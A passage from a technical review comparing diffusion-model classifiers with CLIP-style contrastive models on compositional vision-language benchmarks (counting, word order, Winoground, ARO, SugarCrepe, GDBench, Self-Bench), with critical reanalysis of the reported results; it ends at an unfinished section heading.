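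Image generators also count poorly. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo et al., 2025) found that every model tested drew wrong numbers of objects, and did so more often as the requested number rose. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa et al., 2026) tested numbers from 1 to 100 on five commercial systems, two open models and two methods designed for counting. Accuracy still fell steeply with larger numbers, and all nine were weak above 50.

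Wadhwa and colleagues model the counting failure as objects competing for a limited number of distinguishable regions. If n objects fall at random into M regions, about n(n − 1)/(2M) pairs land in the same region. With 64 regions, that is about 0.1 pairs for four objects and 0.4 for eight, so doubling the number of objects more than quadruples the number of shared-region pairs. This explanation only partly applies to matching, because the objects in an existing picture already have fixed positions.

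Training for small numbers does not seem to teach counting in general. Zhao and colleagues had people check images from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The model drew the right number 95% of the time for four objects, 44% for five and less than 8% for seven or more. GenEval, a common benchmark for this kind of training, only covers numbers up to four, which might explain where the drop starts.

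### Vague numbers in captions

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat et al., 2023) attributes CLIP's poor counting partly to its training captions. People tend to write "a group of" or "many" instead of a number when an image shows more than about six objects. The researchers searched a public collection of 400 million captioned images for those where an object detector found as many objects as the caption said. They found over 158,000 for "two" and only about 100 for "ten". CLIP's training also does little to make it use an exact number when a caption has one, just as it does little to make it use word order.

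"Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten" trained CLIP further on images whose object counts had been verified. Each image came with its true caption and a hard negative with a different number, such as "six dogs" for a picture of three dogs. The test set, CountBench, has 540 images with nine captions each, from "two" to "ten", so random guessing is right 11% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 improved from 32% to 76% accuracy, and its average error fell from 1.5 objects to 0.5. Training on verified images without hard negatives reached only 44%, and training with hard negatives but unverified images reached 50%, so both parts mattered.

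*CountCLIP* (Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the method and reports improved counting with less of the training data and less computation. Neither result shows that CLIP can count in general. Paiss and colleagues did not test numbers above ten, and many of their pictures with high numbers are simple flat arrangements, such as a sheet of nine buttons.

This is good evidence that captions and the training objective limit contrastive models. It does not explain why diffusion models do worse than OpenCLIP, since both kinds of model learned from web captions with the same gaps.

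The evidence on diffusion models concerns generation. In the 2026 study, Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 draws the right number of objects more reliably when that number is common in web captions. Because this is a correlation, they also trained small networks on rendered scenes with one to ten spheres and exact labels. Networks trained on 2,000 images memorised them and reproduced them almost perfectly. Those trained on 10,000 or 50,000 counted badly, and those trained on 100,000 counted better. Results were similar whether all numbers were equally common or small ones dominated, which suggests that the amount of data matters more than its balance.

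Zhao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned three large models on 1,000 to 500,000 pictures with up to fifty objects, and none drew the exact number more than 23% of the time. FLUX.1-dev's average error fell from 13.8 objects to 4.3 after fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures, and was 4.5 after 500,000. They infer that the architecture is the bottleneck.

That conclusion seems too strong. Training stopped after at most 10,000 steps with 64 pictures each, or 640,000 pictures in total, so a model with 500,000 different pictures saw each of them about once. The experiment shows only that more variety doesn't help at a fixed amount of training when the numbers go up to fifty. Jeong and colleagues trained from scratch on numbers up to ten, so the two results don't contradict each other.

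### The text encoder

A diffusion model can only use the number in a caption if its text encoder passes that number on. Paiss and colleagues trained one version of Imagen with the text encoder of the original CLIP and another with that of their retrained CLIP. On simple prompts with numbers from two to ten, the first version drew the right number of objects in 20% of pictures and the second in 50%.

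The text encoder is unlikely to be the main reason for the low matching scores. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 share a text encoder, but Stable Diffusion scores 23% on SPEC and 39% on VisMin, while OpenCLIP scores 42% and 65%. The encoder's output evidently contains enough information about numbers for OpenCLIP to do better. Stable Diffusion 3 medium also uses T5 but counts no better than the older versions. The small networks in the 2026 study had no text encoder and still failed with 10,000 and 50,000 images.

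### A small region in a large sum

The denoising error is averaged over the whole picture, and a miscount may affect only a small part of it. Suppose a picture shows four birds, the fourth covers 2% of it, and the caption "three birds" raises the error there from 0.40 to 0.45. The average error rises by 0.001. If two cubes cover 30% of a picture and exchanging their colours in the caption raises the error there by the same 0.05, the average rises by 0.015, fifteen times as much. With the same random variation, the smaller difference would take 15², or 225, times as many noise draws to detect equally well.

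No study has tested this explanation directly, but some results fit it. When Jeong and colleagues used 100 timesteps instead of 30, all three diffusion models counted better on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, by 3 to 13 points. More draws should help if the differences between captions are small.

The training curves from 2026 also suggest that a network can get better at predicting noise while getting worse at counting. When the small networks were trained on too few images, their counting accuracy peaked early and then declined, first for the highest numbers, while their training loss kept falling. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 medium on SPEC also lowered its training loss but made it worse at counting.

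A second reason why the number in the caption has so little influence on the error may be that the initial noise also influences how many objects appear. Zhao and colleagues combined each of 100 initial noise patterns with 3,000 counting prompts, using a FLUX model that they had fine-tuned on counting. For each pattern, the model put objects in nearly the same places regardless of the prompt and tended to produce a particular number of them. When they marked the intended places in the noise and trained the model on such patterns, the share of pictures with exactly the right number rose from 20% to 85%. Listing every object separately in the prompt raised it only to 26%. In the 2026 study, counting also improved greatly when the spheres in the training pictures had fixed places on a grid.

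Diffusion models seem to take the layout from the noisy picture and use the caption mostly to determine what appears there. If that also holds for matching, the word "three" adds little, because the noisy copy of a photograph already shows where the three birds are. This extension from generation to matching is conjecture, but one could test it by mapping where the error changes between "three birds" and "four birds", much as Fathi and colleagues did for colours.

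## Word order and who does what to whom

The meaning of a caption about an action depends on word order, which matters little for a phrase like "three birds". "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, and only the order shows which animal is being chased. Benchmarks test this with two very different kinds of wrong caption, and papers often report the results side by side as if they measured one ability.

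Some wrong captions describe another possible scene, such as "the cat chases the dog" for an image of a dog chasing a cat. To reject such a caption, a model has to work out what the word order means and compare that with the image. Other wrong captions are scrambles, such as "cat the chases dog the". A model can reject a scramble without using the image, because the scramble isn't grammatical English. But the model may also have no reason to reject it, since "cat", "dog" and "chases" still suggest what the image contains. Winoground uses captions of possible scenes, while the order tasks in ARO use scrambles.

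### How Winoground is built

Thrush and colleagues labelled each of Winoground's 400 sets by the kind of words that change places:

- In an object swap, noun phrases change places. One image shows a mug lying in a lawn ("there is a mug in some grass") and the other a mug with grass growing in it ("there is some grass in a mug").
- In a relation swap, the words that change places are verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs. An example is "a person sits and a dog stands" with "a person stands and a dog sits".
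- A few sets do both, such as "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire".

These labels describe grammar, which doesn't always match the skill a set requires. The person and dog set is a relation swap, but it requires giving each the right posture, which resembles attribute binding. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" would also be a relation swap, because the adjectives change places, but we would normally say the pair tests position.

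Each caption in Winoground matches one image in its pair and not the other, so a model that always scores the more ordinary sentence higher gets a text score of 0%. People recruited online reach 89.5%.

### The 2023 result and the 2025 rerun

Li and colleagues reported a text score of 38.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.0, against 33.0% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and 28.2% for CLIP ViT-L/14. They concluded that the generative approach has better compositional reasoning. In 2025, Jeong and colleagues reran the benchmark and got 36% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 34% for both Stable Diffusion 3 medium and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Random scoring would give a text score of 25%.

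| Model | Test | Object swaps | Relation swaps | Both | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2023 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| | 2025 | 28 | 25 | 58 | 28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2023 | 39.0 | 26.6 | 57.7 | 33.0 |
| | 2025 | 40 | 27 | 58 | 34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 2023 | 46.1 | 29.2 | 80.8 | 38.5 |
| | 2025 | 39 | 30 | 54 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2025 | 33 | 33 | 54 | 32 |
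| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2025 | 33 | 33 | 42 | 34 |

The contrastive models' scores in the two studies agree to within about a point, so the images and captions were probably the same. Both studies appear to have used all 400 sets, since Jeong and colleagues mention taking subsets only of EQBench and VisMin. They also compared the diffusion models with five contrastive models instead of two, but this doesn't affect the diffusion scores.

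The number of noise draws is the most obvious difference. Li and colleagues got 38.5% with 1,000 draws per pairing, and Jeong and colleagues got 36% with 30. Krojer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got 32.3% with 10 draws and 37.5% with 250. Across the four results, the score rises with the number of draws. They come from two versions of the model and three programs, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that much of the drop in 2025 is sampling noise. Li and colleagues also chose between squared and absolute error separately for each dataset, which may have raised their score a little if they did so here.

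None of these leads is large. With 400 sets, the standard error of a score near 36% is about 2.4 points. The lead over OpenCLIP was 22 sets in 2023 and about 8 sets in 2025. The 2025 table also has at least one mistake, because it lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 32% overall, which is lower than its score on every type of swap (at least 33%).

Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored about the same on relation swaps both times (29% and then 30%) and did worse only on the object swaps and the 26 mixed sets. In the rerun, the three diffusion models scored 30% to 33% on relation swaps and the five contrastive models 21% to 27%. This advantage is modest, but it is on the same type of swap as the cubes.

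A model that ignored word order would score close to 0, so a score close to 25% does not mean that a model is guessing. A model that passes 33% of the sets chooses the right caption for about two images in three, if it gets exactly one of its two choices right in each of the remaining sets. Such a model is somewhat sensitive to what word order means, though far below the human level.

### Scrambled captions

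ARO's two order tasks use photographs from COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of captioned photographs. Each photograph comes with its true caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. These are the results of Jeong and colleagues, in percent:

| Model | Score | Flickr30K order | COCO order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three CLIP models | cosine similarity | 56–59 | 47–52 |
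| Two OpenCLIP models | cosine similarity | 38–40 | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | denoising error | 32 | 23 |
| | attention | 85 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | denoising error | 34 | 25 |
| | attention | 77 | 58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | denoising error | 18 | 16 |
| | attention | 20 | 17 |

With the denoising error, the diffusion models score between 16% and 34%, and Stable Diffusion 3 medium is below chance on both tasks. This score measures how much a caption helps the network denoise the picture, not whether the caption is good English, and the diffusion classifier gives every caption the same prior probability. If "dog", "tree" and "behind" help equally in any order, all five captions have nearly the same error and the choice between them is close to random.

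The 85% for the attention score, Discffusion, is harder to explain. One possibility is that cross-attention contains information about word order that the averaged denoising error loses. In that case, the attention score should also do well on Winoground, where word order determines the scene. It does badly there. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has a text score of 20%, compared with 32% for the denoising error, and with version 2.0 it has 30%, compared with 36%. (He's tests, in which Discffusion did better than the diffusion classifier on Winoground, involved further training.)

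A more likely explanation is that the attention score is sensitive to whether the caption is a normal sentence. The text encoder's vector for a word depends on the words around it, and Discffusion's score depends mostly on the highest attention values. An ordinary sentence might therefore produce higher peaks than a scrambled one, whatever the picture shows. A simple control would be to pair the five captions with an unrelated photograph. If the intact caption still got the highest attention score about 85% of the time, the score would be measuring fluency. The effect isn't common to all attention scores, because it disappears with Stable Diffusion 3 medium.

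The gap between 32% and 85% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Flickr30K order is therefore weak evidence for or against compositional understanding. The low score shows that scrambling a caption hardly changes how much it helps the network, and the high score may not depend on the image.

### Captions that win without an image

A text-only language model can solve the ARO order tasks by choosing the most probable sentence. It can also solve many pairs in ARO's relation task, such as "the man is wearing the shirt" and "the shirt is wearing the man". ARO's wrong captions come from rules that swap or shuffle words regardless of whether the result makes sense, so most are much less probable than the correct captions.

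This can distort a matching score if the score includes the probability of the caption itself. Consider a model that writes captions, scored by the probability P(C | x) it gives to the caption C for the image x. By Bayes' rule,

log P(C | x) = i(x; C) + log P(C)

where i(x; C) is again the pointwise mutual information and P(C) the caption's prior probability. Suppose the image shows grass in a mug. The right caption has a mutual information of 5 with the image and the wrong one, "there is a mug in some grass", has 3. But the wrong caption is the more common sentence, with log P(C) = −20 against −24. The scores are then 5 − 24 = −19 for the right caption and 3 − 20 = −17 for the wrong one, so the model chooses wrongly although it has correctly registered that the right caption fits better.

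The remedy is to subtract some of the caption's own probability:

s(C, x) = log P(C | x) − α log P(C)

In the example, any α above 0.5 gives the right answer, and α = 1 leaves only the mutual information. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) calls this correction α-debiasing and applies it to ARO and SugarCrepe, among other benchmarks.

The best α depends on how the benchmark's captions were chosen. In Winoground, each caption is correct for exactly one of the two images in its example, so its probability P(C) carries no information about the answer and α should be 1. In ARO, the correct caption is nearly always the more natural one, so leaving P(C) in the score helps. A bias toward natural captions can therefore raise a model's score on ARO and lower it on Winoground.

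In theory, diffusion models and contrastive models both avoid this problem. The denoising error estimates log p(x | C), which does not include P(C). Contrastive training compares true pairs with random ones, and the ideal score for that task is the mutual information plus a constant. But these results apply to captions like those the models were trained on. Scrambled captions hardly ever occur in the training data, so the theory doesn't determine what a network will do with them. CLIP's 47% to 59% on the order tasks suggests its similarity score drops somewhat when a caption is not a normal sentence.

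### Relations in ARO and SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe in 2023 to replace benchmarks that a model could pass without the image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* explains that they used large language models, including ChatGPT, to write more natural wrong captions than rule-based templates produce. Pearson and colleagues observed that the right captions are still somewhat more probable, so the benchmark reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

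Jeong and colleagues ran both benchmarks. Each item has one image and two captions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The "error" rows use the diffusion classifier and the "attention" rows use Discffusion.

| Model | ARO relation | SugarCrepe relation |
|---|---|---|
| Three CLIP models | 51–53 | 65–71 |
| Two OpenCLIP models | 50–51 | 72–73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, error | 52 | 66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, attention | 62 | 59 |
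| Stable Diffusion 2.0, error | 50 | 68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, attention | 58 | 76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium, error | 48 | 58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium, attention | 49 | 60 |

The models do better on SugarCrepe than on ARO's relation task, even though SugarCrepe has fewer shortcuts. This is probably because the two benchmarks edit captions differently. SugarCrepe's wrong captions replace the relation with another one, so a model can pass by recognising which relation word fits the picture, without tracking who does what to whom. ARO's wrong captions keep the same words but swap the two nouns.

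On ARO, both the diffusion classifiers and the contrastive models score at chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 63% for CLIP on such pairs, and the difference may come from how each study averages over the relations. The chance-level scores are the clearest negative result on who does what to whom, because the models could have reached the right answer in two independent ways. They could have used the image or ruled out implausible captions, such as one in which a shirt wears a man, but they apparently did neither.

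Attention scores did better on ARO relation with the two older models, at 62% and 58%, but those models' results on scrambled captions make it doubtful that the gain comes from the picture. The 76% on SugarCrepe with version 2.0 is more interesting because it is higher than every contrastive model's score on captions designed to be natural. With version 1.5, attention scored only 59%, seven points below the denoising error.

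EQBench has three tasks about actions, which use pairs of similar video frames with two captions per pair. The results below are text scores on about 20 sets per task. On cooking videos, the diffusion models scored 40% to 55% and the contrastive models 40% to 80%. On the other two tasks, the diffusion models scored 5% to 30% and the contrastive models 10% to 25%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the best result on one of these, 30%, but that is only one more set than the best contrastive model got right. These results give no sign that diffusion models are better at recognising actions.

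### GDBench: the same model in both directions

Most of these tests fix the image and vary the caption. Krojer and colleagues designed GDBench to test the opposite direction as well. Its seven tasks are:

- Flickr30K, where the model has to find the right caption or the right image among ten similar candidates;
- Winoground, with both the text score and the image score;
- ARO, with captions to choose from;
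- SVO, with a caption and two photographs that differ in the subject, the verb or the object, such as a person standing or sitting at a window;
- ImageCoDe, with a detailed description and ten nearly identical images, either photographs or video frames;
- CLEVR, with rendered shapes and two captions;
- Pets, with photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs.

The table gives Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy in percent before and after the training described below, with 250 noise draws per image and caption. All image-choice results use the correction by the unconditional error.

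| Task | Chance | CLIP RN50x64 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a caption** | | | | | |
| Flickr30K | 10 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Winoground, text score | 25 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 39.5 |
| ARO relation | 50 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| ARO order, COCO | 20 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 23.5 | 34.4 |
| ARO order, Flickr30K | 20 | 58.8 | 39.8 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
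| CLEVR, average | 50 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| Pets | 2.7 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| **Choosing an image** | | | | | |
| Flickr30K | 10 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Winoground, image score | 25 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| SVO, verb | 50 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| SVO, subject | 50 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| SVO, object | 50 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 86.2 | 84.7 |
| ImageCoDe, photographs | 10 | 51.6 | 69.8 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
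| ImageCoDe, video frames | 10 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 21.0 |

Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion does better than both contrastive models at choosing captions on Winoground and CLEVR, but worse than both on every task that involves choosing an image. The difference is clearest on Flickr30K, which tests both kinds of choice. Stable Diffusion is 1.5 points behind OpenCLIP at choosing captions and 18 points behind at choosing images. If anything, this comparison puts the contrastive models at a disadvantage, because Krojer and colleagues used a CLIP model to select the ten most similar candidates. Stable Diffusion's lead over OpenCLIP on Winoground is partly due to the use of a smaller OpenCLIP model as the baseline. The larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2, scored 33% to 34% in the other two studies.

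The Winoground image scores are low for every model. Stable Diffusion passes 0.25% of the sets without the correction and 10.2% with it, less than half the score expected by chance. Even with the correction, one image usually scores higher whichever caption is used. The contrastive models have the same weakness.

On GDBench, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did better than 1.5 on most tasks but not on ARO. The larger and newer Stable Diffusion XL did worse than 2.1 on everything except three of ARO's parts, and worse than 1.5 on most tasks. It also gave two candidates exactly the same top score far more often than 2.1 did. Krojer and colleagues found no bug in their code. The ties resemble a rounding problem that Jeong and colleagues later found with 16-bit numbers. Rounding could explain part of the drop, but nobody seems to have tested this for Stable Diffusion XL.

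### Fine-tuning on hard negatives

A diffusion model's ordinary training never includes a wrong caption, so it does not directly teach the model to give a higher error for "goats keep watch on a herd of men" than for "men keep watch on a herd of goats". Krojer and colleagues added such swapped captions to the training, along with images that CLIP rates as similar to the correct one. They trained only small layers added to the network's cross-attention and left the text encoder unchanged.

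The fine-tuned model did better on all seven caption tasks in the table above. But there were two changes at once, because the captions from COCO are also much cleaner than the web captions on which Stable Diffusion was first trained. To separate the two, Krojer and colleagues trained several versions and compared them with only 10 noise draws:

| Training | Winoground, text | ARO relation | ARO order, COCO | Flickr30K, captions | Flickr30K, images | Winoground, image |
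|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 55.3 | 46.1 | 9.0 |
| COCO, right pairs only | 35.0 | 53.2 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 48.2 | 10.3 |
| COCO and swapped captions | 33.7 | 52.9 | 34.9 | 60.9 | 47.0 | 9.6 |
| COCO and similar images | 33.7 | 52.4 | 30.6 | 61.1 | 52.9 | 10.5 |
| COCO, swapped and random captions, similar images | 30.8 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 9.8 |

Most of the improvement in choosing captions came from the clean data alone. Adding swapped captions changed the scores by about a point in either direction. Adding similar images improved the scores for choosing images on Flickr30K by nearly five points. In the larger table, the version with all the hard negatives beats the original on Winoground by 39.5% to 37.5%. Here, with fewer draws, it loses by 30.8% to 32.3%. Since the sign of the difference changes with the number of draws, the difference is probably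 too small to matter.

By contrast, CLIP's accuracy on swapped relations rose by 18 points after Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it on hard negatives. The difference may be partly because Krojer and colleagues capped how much their model could gain from raising its error on wrong captions. Without the cap, less than one epoch into training, accuracy on scrambled COCO captions jumped to 63.1%, but accuracy on Pets fell to 53.2%, from 60.9% before fine-tuning. Shortly afterwards the model was at chance on every task. Training a model to raise its error on wrong captions can easily destroy it, and the jump on scrambled captions shows that this benchmark is a poor measure of a model's other abilities.

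Fine-tuning also changed the images the model generates. Krojer and colleagues took 104 prompts from DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut", and generated images with both models, using two random seeds per prompt. One of them judged the 208 pairs without knowing which model had made which image. The fine-tuned model matched the prompt better in 60 pairs and the original in 33, while 115 were ties. For one prompt, which asked for a green book on a red book on a blue book, the original got the stack completely wrong and the fine-tuned model came quite close.

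A split of 60 to 33 would happen by chance only about one time in 200, although relying on a single judge from the research team is not ideal. But the model with hard negatives beat the version trained only on right pairs by just 50 to 38, which could easily be chance. So better captions again account for much of the gain, and the evidence for hard negatives themselves is weak.

### Moving the knowledge into CLIP

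If a diffusion model captures something about word order that CLIP misses, CLIP might learn it through distillation, in which one model helps train another, and keep its own speed. SDS-CLIP (Basu et al., 2023) fine-tunes CLIP on its usual loss plus Stable Diffusion's denoising error. A learned map turns CLIP's image vector into an input for Stable Diffusion's network, which then predicts noise given the caption. To lower this error, CLIP has to put into its image vector whatever the network needs to use the caption. Stable Diffusion is needed only during training, so matching afterwards takes no more compute than with any CLIP model.

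Basu and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points on Winoground and up to 3 points on ARO. The CLIP models in the 2025 rerun start between 27% and 31% on Winoground, so the largest gain would bring one of them to about the level of the diffusion classifier. This suggests that much of the diffusion classifier's small advantage can be transferred to CLIP. Even with that gain, most of the sets would remain unsolved, and the Winoground gain is similar in size to the differences caused by the number of noise draws.

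### What the text encoder lets through

The denoising network receives only the vectors that the text encoder makes from the caption. If the encoder produced the same vectors for "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog", as in Wang and colleagues' small networks without word order, the two captions would always get the same score, however good the denoiser was. Even when the vectors differ, the denoiser may not use the difference.

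Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 share a text encoder, so Li and colleagues attributed Stable Diffusion's lead on Winoground to better binding of concepts to images. This is plausible, but the lead could also arise because the two models use different parts of the encoder's output. OpenCLIP compares the image with a single vector for the whole caption. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention has access to a vector for every word, and these vectors may preserve some information about word order that the single vector loses.

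To see whether diffusion models had learned something different from contrastive ones, Krojer and colleagues compared which examples Stable Diffusion, CLIP and BLIP got right on three datasets. Stable Diffusion's correct answers overlapped with CLIP's and BLIP's about as much as those two models' answers overlapped with each other, and perhaps more. The researchers suspect this is because Stable Diffusion relies on a frozen CLIP text encoder. If so, a diffusion model may inherit many of CLIP's weaknesses.

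Li and colleagues expected models with T5 to do better, since T5 was trained on far more text than OpenCLIP's encoder, which learned from captions. Stable Diffusion 3 medium made it possible to test this with an open model, but it scored 34% on Winoground, 48% on ARO relation and 58% on SugarCrepe relation, no better overall than version 2.0 on any of the three. However, it led on several position tasks and failed simple controls on colours and shapes, so its low scores may have little to do with the text encoder.

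Hemmat and colleagues suggest a reason why T5 isn't enough. They think T5's vectors contain the information about who does what, but in a form learned from language, not images. The diffusion network has to learn how this form corresponds to images, and its training does not directly encourage this. Photographs of a man and a shirt nearly always show the man wearing the shirt, so the network can usually predict this from the words alone and gains little by using their order. CLIP's training seems to permit a similar shortcut.

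ORCA adds a second training loss. It maps T5's vector for the prompt into the same space as CLIP's and subtracts CLIP's vector, which should leave mainly the information that T5 captures and CLIP doesn't. This difference determines which part of the diffusion network's internal state has to predict features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions. With a network of 458 million parameters, ORCA scored 0.291 on GenEval, where 1 would mean that every generated picture matched its prompt. It needed half as much training as the strongest competing method, which scored lower. The largest gains were in binding, spatial relations and prompts with several objects.

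This supports the idea that the denoiser's use of the text is a bottleneck as well as the text itself, at least in networks of this size trained from scratch on COCO. The improvement is in generated pictures, though, and a score of 0.291 means most prompts still fail. Running the diffusion classifier on Winoground with two networks that differ only in the added loss could show whether matching improves too.

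## How results depend on image source and noise level

Stable Diffusion 3 medium follows prompts far more reliably than earlier versions when generating images, but it is worse at matching captions to images. Jeong and colleagues measured its overall accuracy on compositional benchmarks at 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. It leads on position, but its results elsewhere are weak, even at recognising objects. On VisMin's object task, where the wrong caption names an object that is not in the picture, its text score is 46%, compared with 79% and 80% for versions 1.5 and 2.0.

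Diffusion models perform differently at drawing and matching, which is odd because both use the same noise predictions. One possible explanation is that the benchmark images look unlike anything the model draws, so its predictions for them are poor. Another is that its predictions are good at some noise levels and useless at others, and an equal-weight average mixes the two. Jeong and colleagues tested both explanations.

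### Self-Bench

Self-Bench can test each model on images it generated itself, which removes unfamiliar images from the comparison. The prompts come from GenEval and cover 80 kinds of object and six tasks. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 medium each generated four images per prompt. The correct caption for an image is the prompt that produced it, and the wrong captions come from the same task.

Image generators often get prompts wrong, so three people marked every picture as good, ambiguous or wrong. The full set contains all pictures, and the correct set contains only those that all three marked as good.

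| Task | Example | Captions to choose from | Pictures per model | Correct, SD 1.5 | Correct, SD 2.0 | Correct, SD 3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | a bench | 80 | 320 | 271 | 271 | 314 |
| Two objects | a microwave and a bench | 101 | 396 | 105 | 129 | 306 |
| Colour | a green skateboard | 10 | 376 | 219 | 263 | 314 |
| Colour binding | a black car and a green parking meter | up to 100 | 400 | 18 | 36 | 252 |
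| Position | a laptop left of a cow | 4 | 400 | 6 | 19 | 113 |
| Counting | four microwaves | 4 | 320 | 98 | 111 | 230 |

These counts also measure how well each model generates images. Stable Diffusion 3 medium generated 63% of its colour-binding images correctly, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated only 9% correctly.

### Own pictures and other models' pictures

A test is in-domain if the same model generated and matches the images, and cross-domain if a different model generated them. The table gives the percentage of right choices on the correct sets. Each cross-domain cell has two figures, one for each of the other models' images, with the older model's first.

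| Task | SD 1.5, own | SD 1.5, others' | SD 2.0, own | SD 2.0, others' | SD 3 medium, own | SD 3 medium, others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 100 | 99, 100 | 100 | 99, 99 | 100 | 81, 87 |
| Two objects | 90 | 90, 88 | 98 | 85, 92 | 98 | 57, 63 |
| Colour | 98 | 89, 82 | 98 | 91, 87 | 98 | 88, 90 |
| Colour binding | 83 | 42, 58 | 88 | 50, 63 | 95 | 56, 53 |
| Position | 67 | 26, 30 | 84 | 67, 34 | 89 | 33, 42 |
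| Counting | 76 | 59, 60 | 95 | 49, 61 | 91 | 53, 57 |

All three models are much less accurate on binding, position and counting when another model generated the images. Only Stable Diffusion 3 medium is also much less accurate on plain objects. Jeong and colleagues describe its images as glossy, sharp and well centred, and suggest that it was trained on a smaller, more heavily filtered set of images than the older versions. Photographs and images generated by older models may therefore be unlike its training data.

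Part of Stable Diffusion 3 medium's drop in accuracy on other models' images comes from sampling too few noise levels. Using 100 noise levels instead of 30 raised its accuracy on the two-object task from 57% to 78% on version 2.0's images and from 52% to 70% on version 1.5's. The same change raised the older models' accuracy by at most about four points on one another's images or on version 3 medium's.

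Stable Diffusion 3 medium is far better than the contrastive models at colour binding and position when tested on images it generated. On those images, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 49% on colour binding and 33% on position. The advantage doesn't carry over to images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, where both models scored 53% on colour binding.

### Recognising the picture or the prompt

Some of these cells are based on very few pictures. The 67% for version 1.5 on position is four out of six, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 96%, and the six include one "left of" and no "right of". Stable Diffusion 3 medium got five of the same six right at one input size and two at another. Version 2.0's 84% is 16 out of 19, with an interval from about 60% to 97%. Only the 113 pictures from version 3 medium allow a reasonably firm conclusion about position.

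In-domain tests are also partly circular. The diffusion classifier estimates how probable a picture is given each caption, and the model assigns high probability to pictures it generated from a prompt, given that same prompt. If "four birds" produced a picture of three birds, the same model might still give "four birds" the lowest denoising error, because it tends to draw three birds for that prompt.

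Jeong and colleagues test whether a model only recognises its own prompts by comparing its accuracy on the correct pictures with its accuracy on all of them. Accuracy is generally higher on the correct pictures. Version 2.0, for example, scores 95% on the correct counting pictures and 78% on all of them. The content of the picture therefore matters, since a model that only recognised its own prompts should do equally well on both sets.

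However, the comparison does not rule out a preference for the generating prompt. A model's accuracies on the two sets also determine how often it chose that prompt for the rejected pictures. On position, version 3 medium was right on 72% of all 400 pictures (288) and 89% of the 113 correct ones (about 101), so it chose the generating prompt for about 187 of the 287 rejected pictures, or 65%. The next table gives the same percentage for four tasks, with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 on the same rejected pictures for comparison. These percentages could be off by a few points because the published accuracies are rounded.

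| Task | Guessing | SD 1.5 | OpenCLIP | SD 2.0 | OpenCLIP | SD 3 medium | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 1 | 61 | 36 | 74 | 55 | 98 | 88 |
| Colour binding | about 1 | 55 | 30 | 68 | 43 | 84 | 44 |
| Position | 25 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 44 | 65 | 37 |
| Counting | 25 | 60 | 32 | 69 | 32 | 70 | 51 |

A rejected picture may still fit its prompt better than the other captions, for instance if one object is half hidden, which would explain why OpenCLIP often chooses the prompt too. But the model that generated the picture chooses the prompt more often than OpenCLIP does in every case. Counting gives the clearest comparison, because OpenCLIP counts at least about as well as the diffusion models on the correct pictures. On the rejected ones, OpenCLIP chose the prompt 32% to 51% of the time, while the diffusion models chose it 60% to 70% of the time. Some of the diffusion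 models' in-domain accuracy therefore probably comes from recognising their own prompts. One could test this by giving each rejected picture a caption that describes what it actually shows and checking whether the model that generated it prefers that caption.

Jeong and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.77 between how often a model draws a prompt correctly and how well it matches its own correct pictures. They take this as a sign that better generators can apply their compositional knowledge to matching when the images are of a kind they can generate. The correlation is based on 18 pairs of numbers, one for each model and task. Much of it reflects differences in task difficulty, since every model does well on single objects and poorly on position. Comparing the models only within each task lowers the correlation to about 0.53, which still supports the claim, but only weakly, because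 there are three models per task and a few of the sets are very small. In counting, version 2.0 matches slightly better than version 3 medium, although it draws the right number half as often.

### Why the middle noise levels matter

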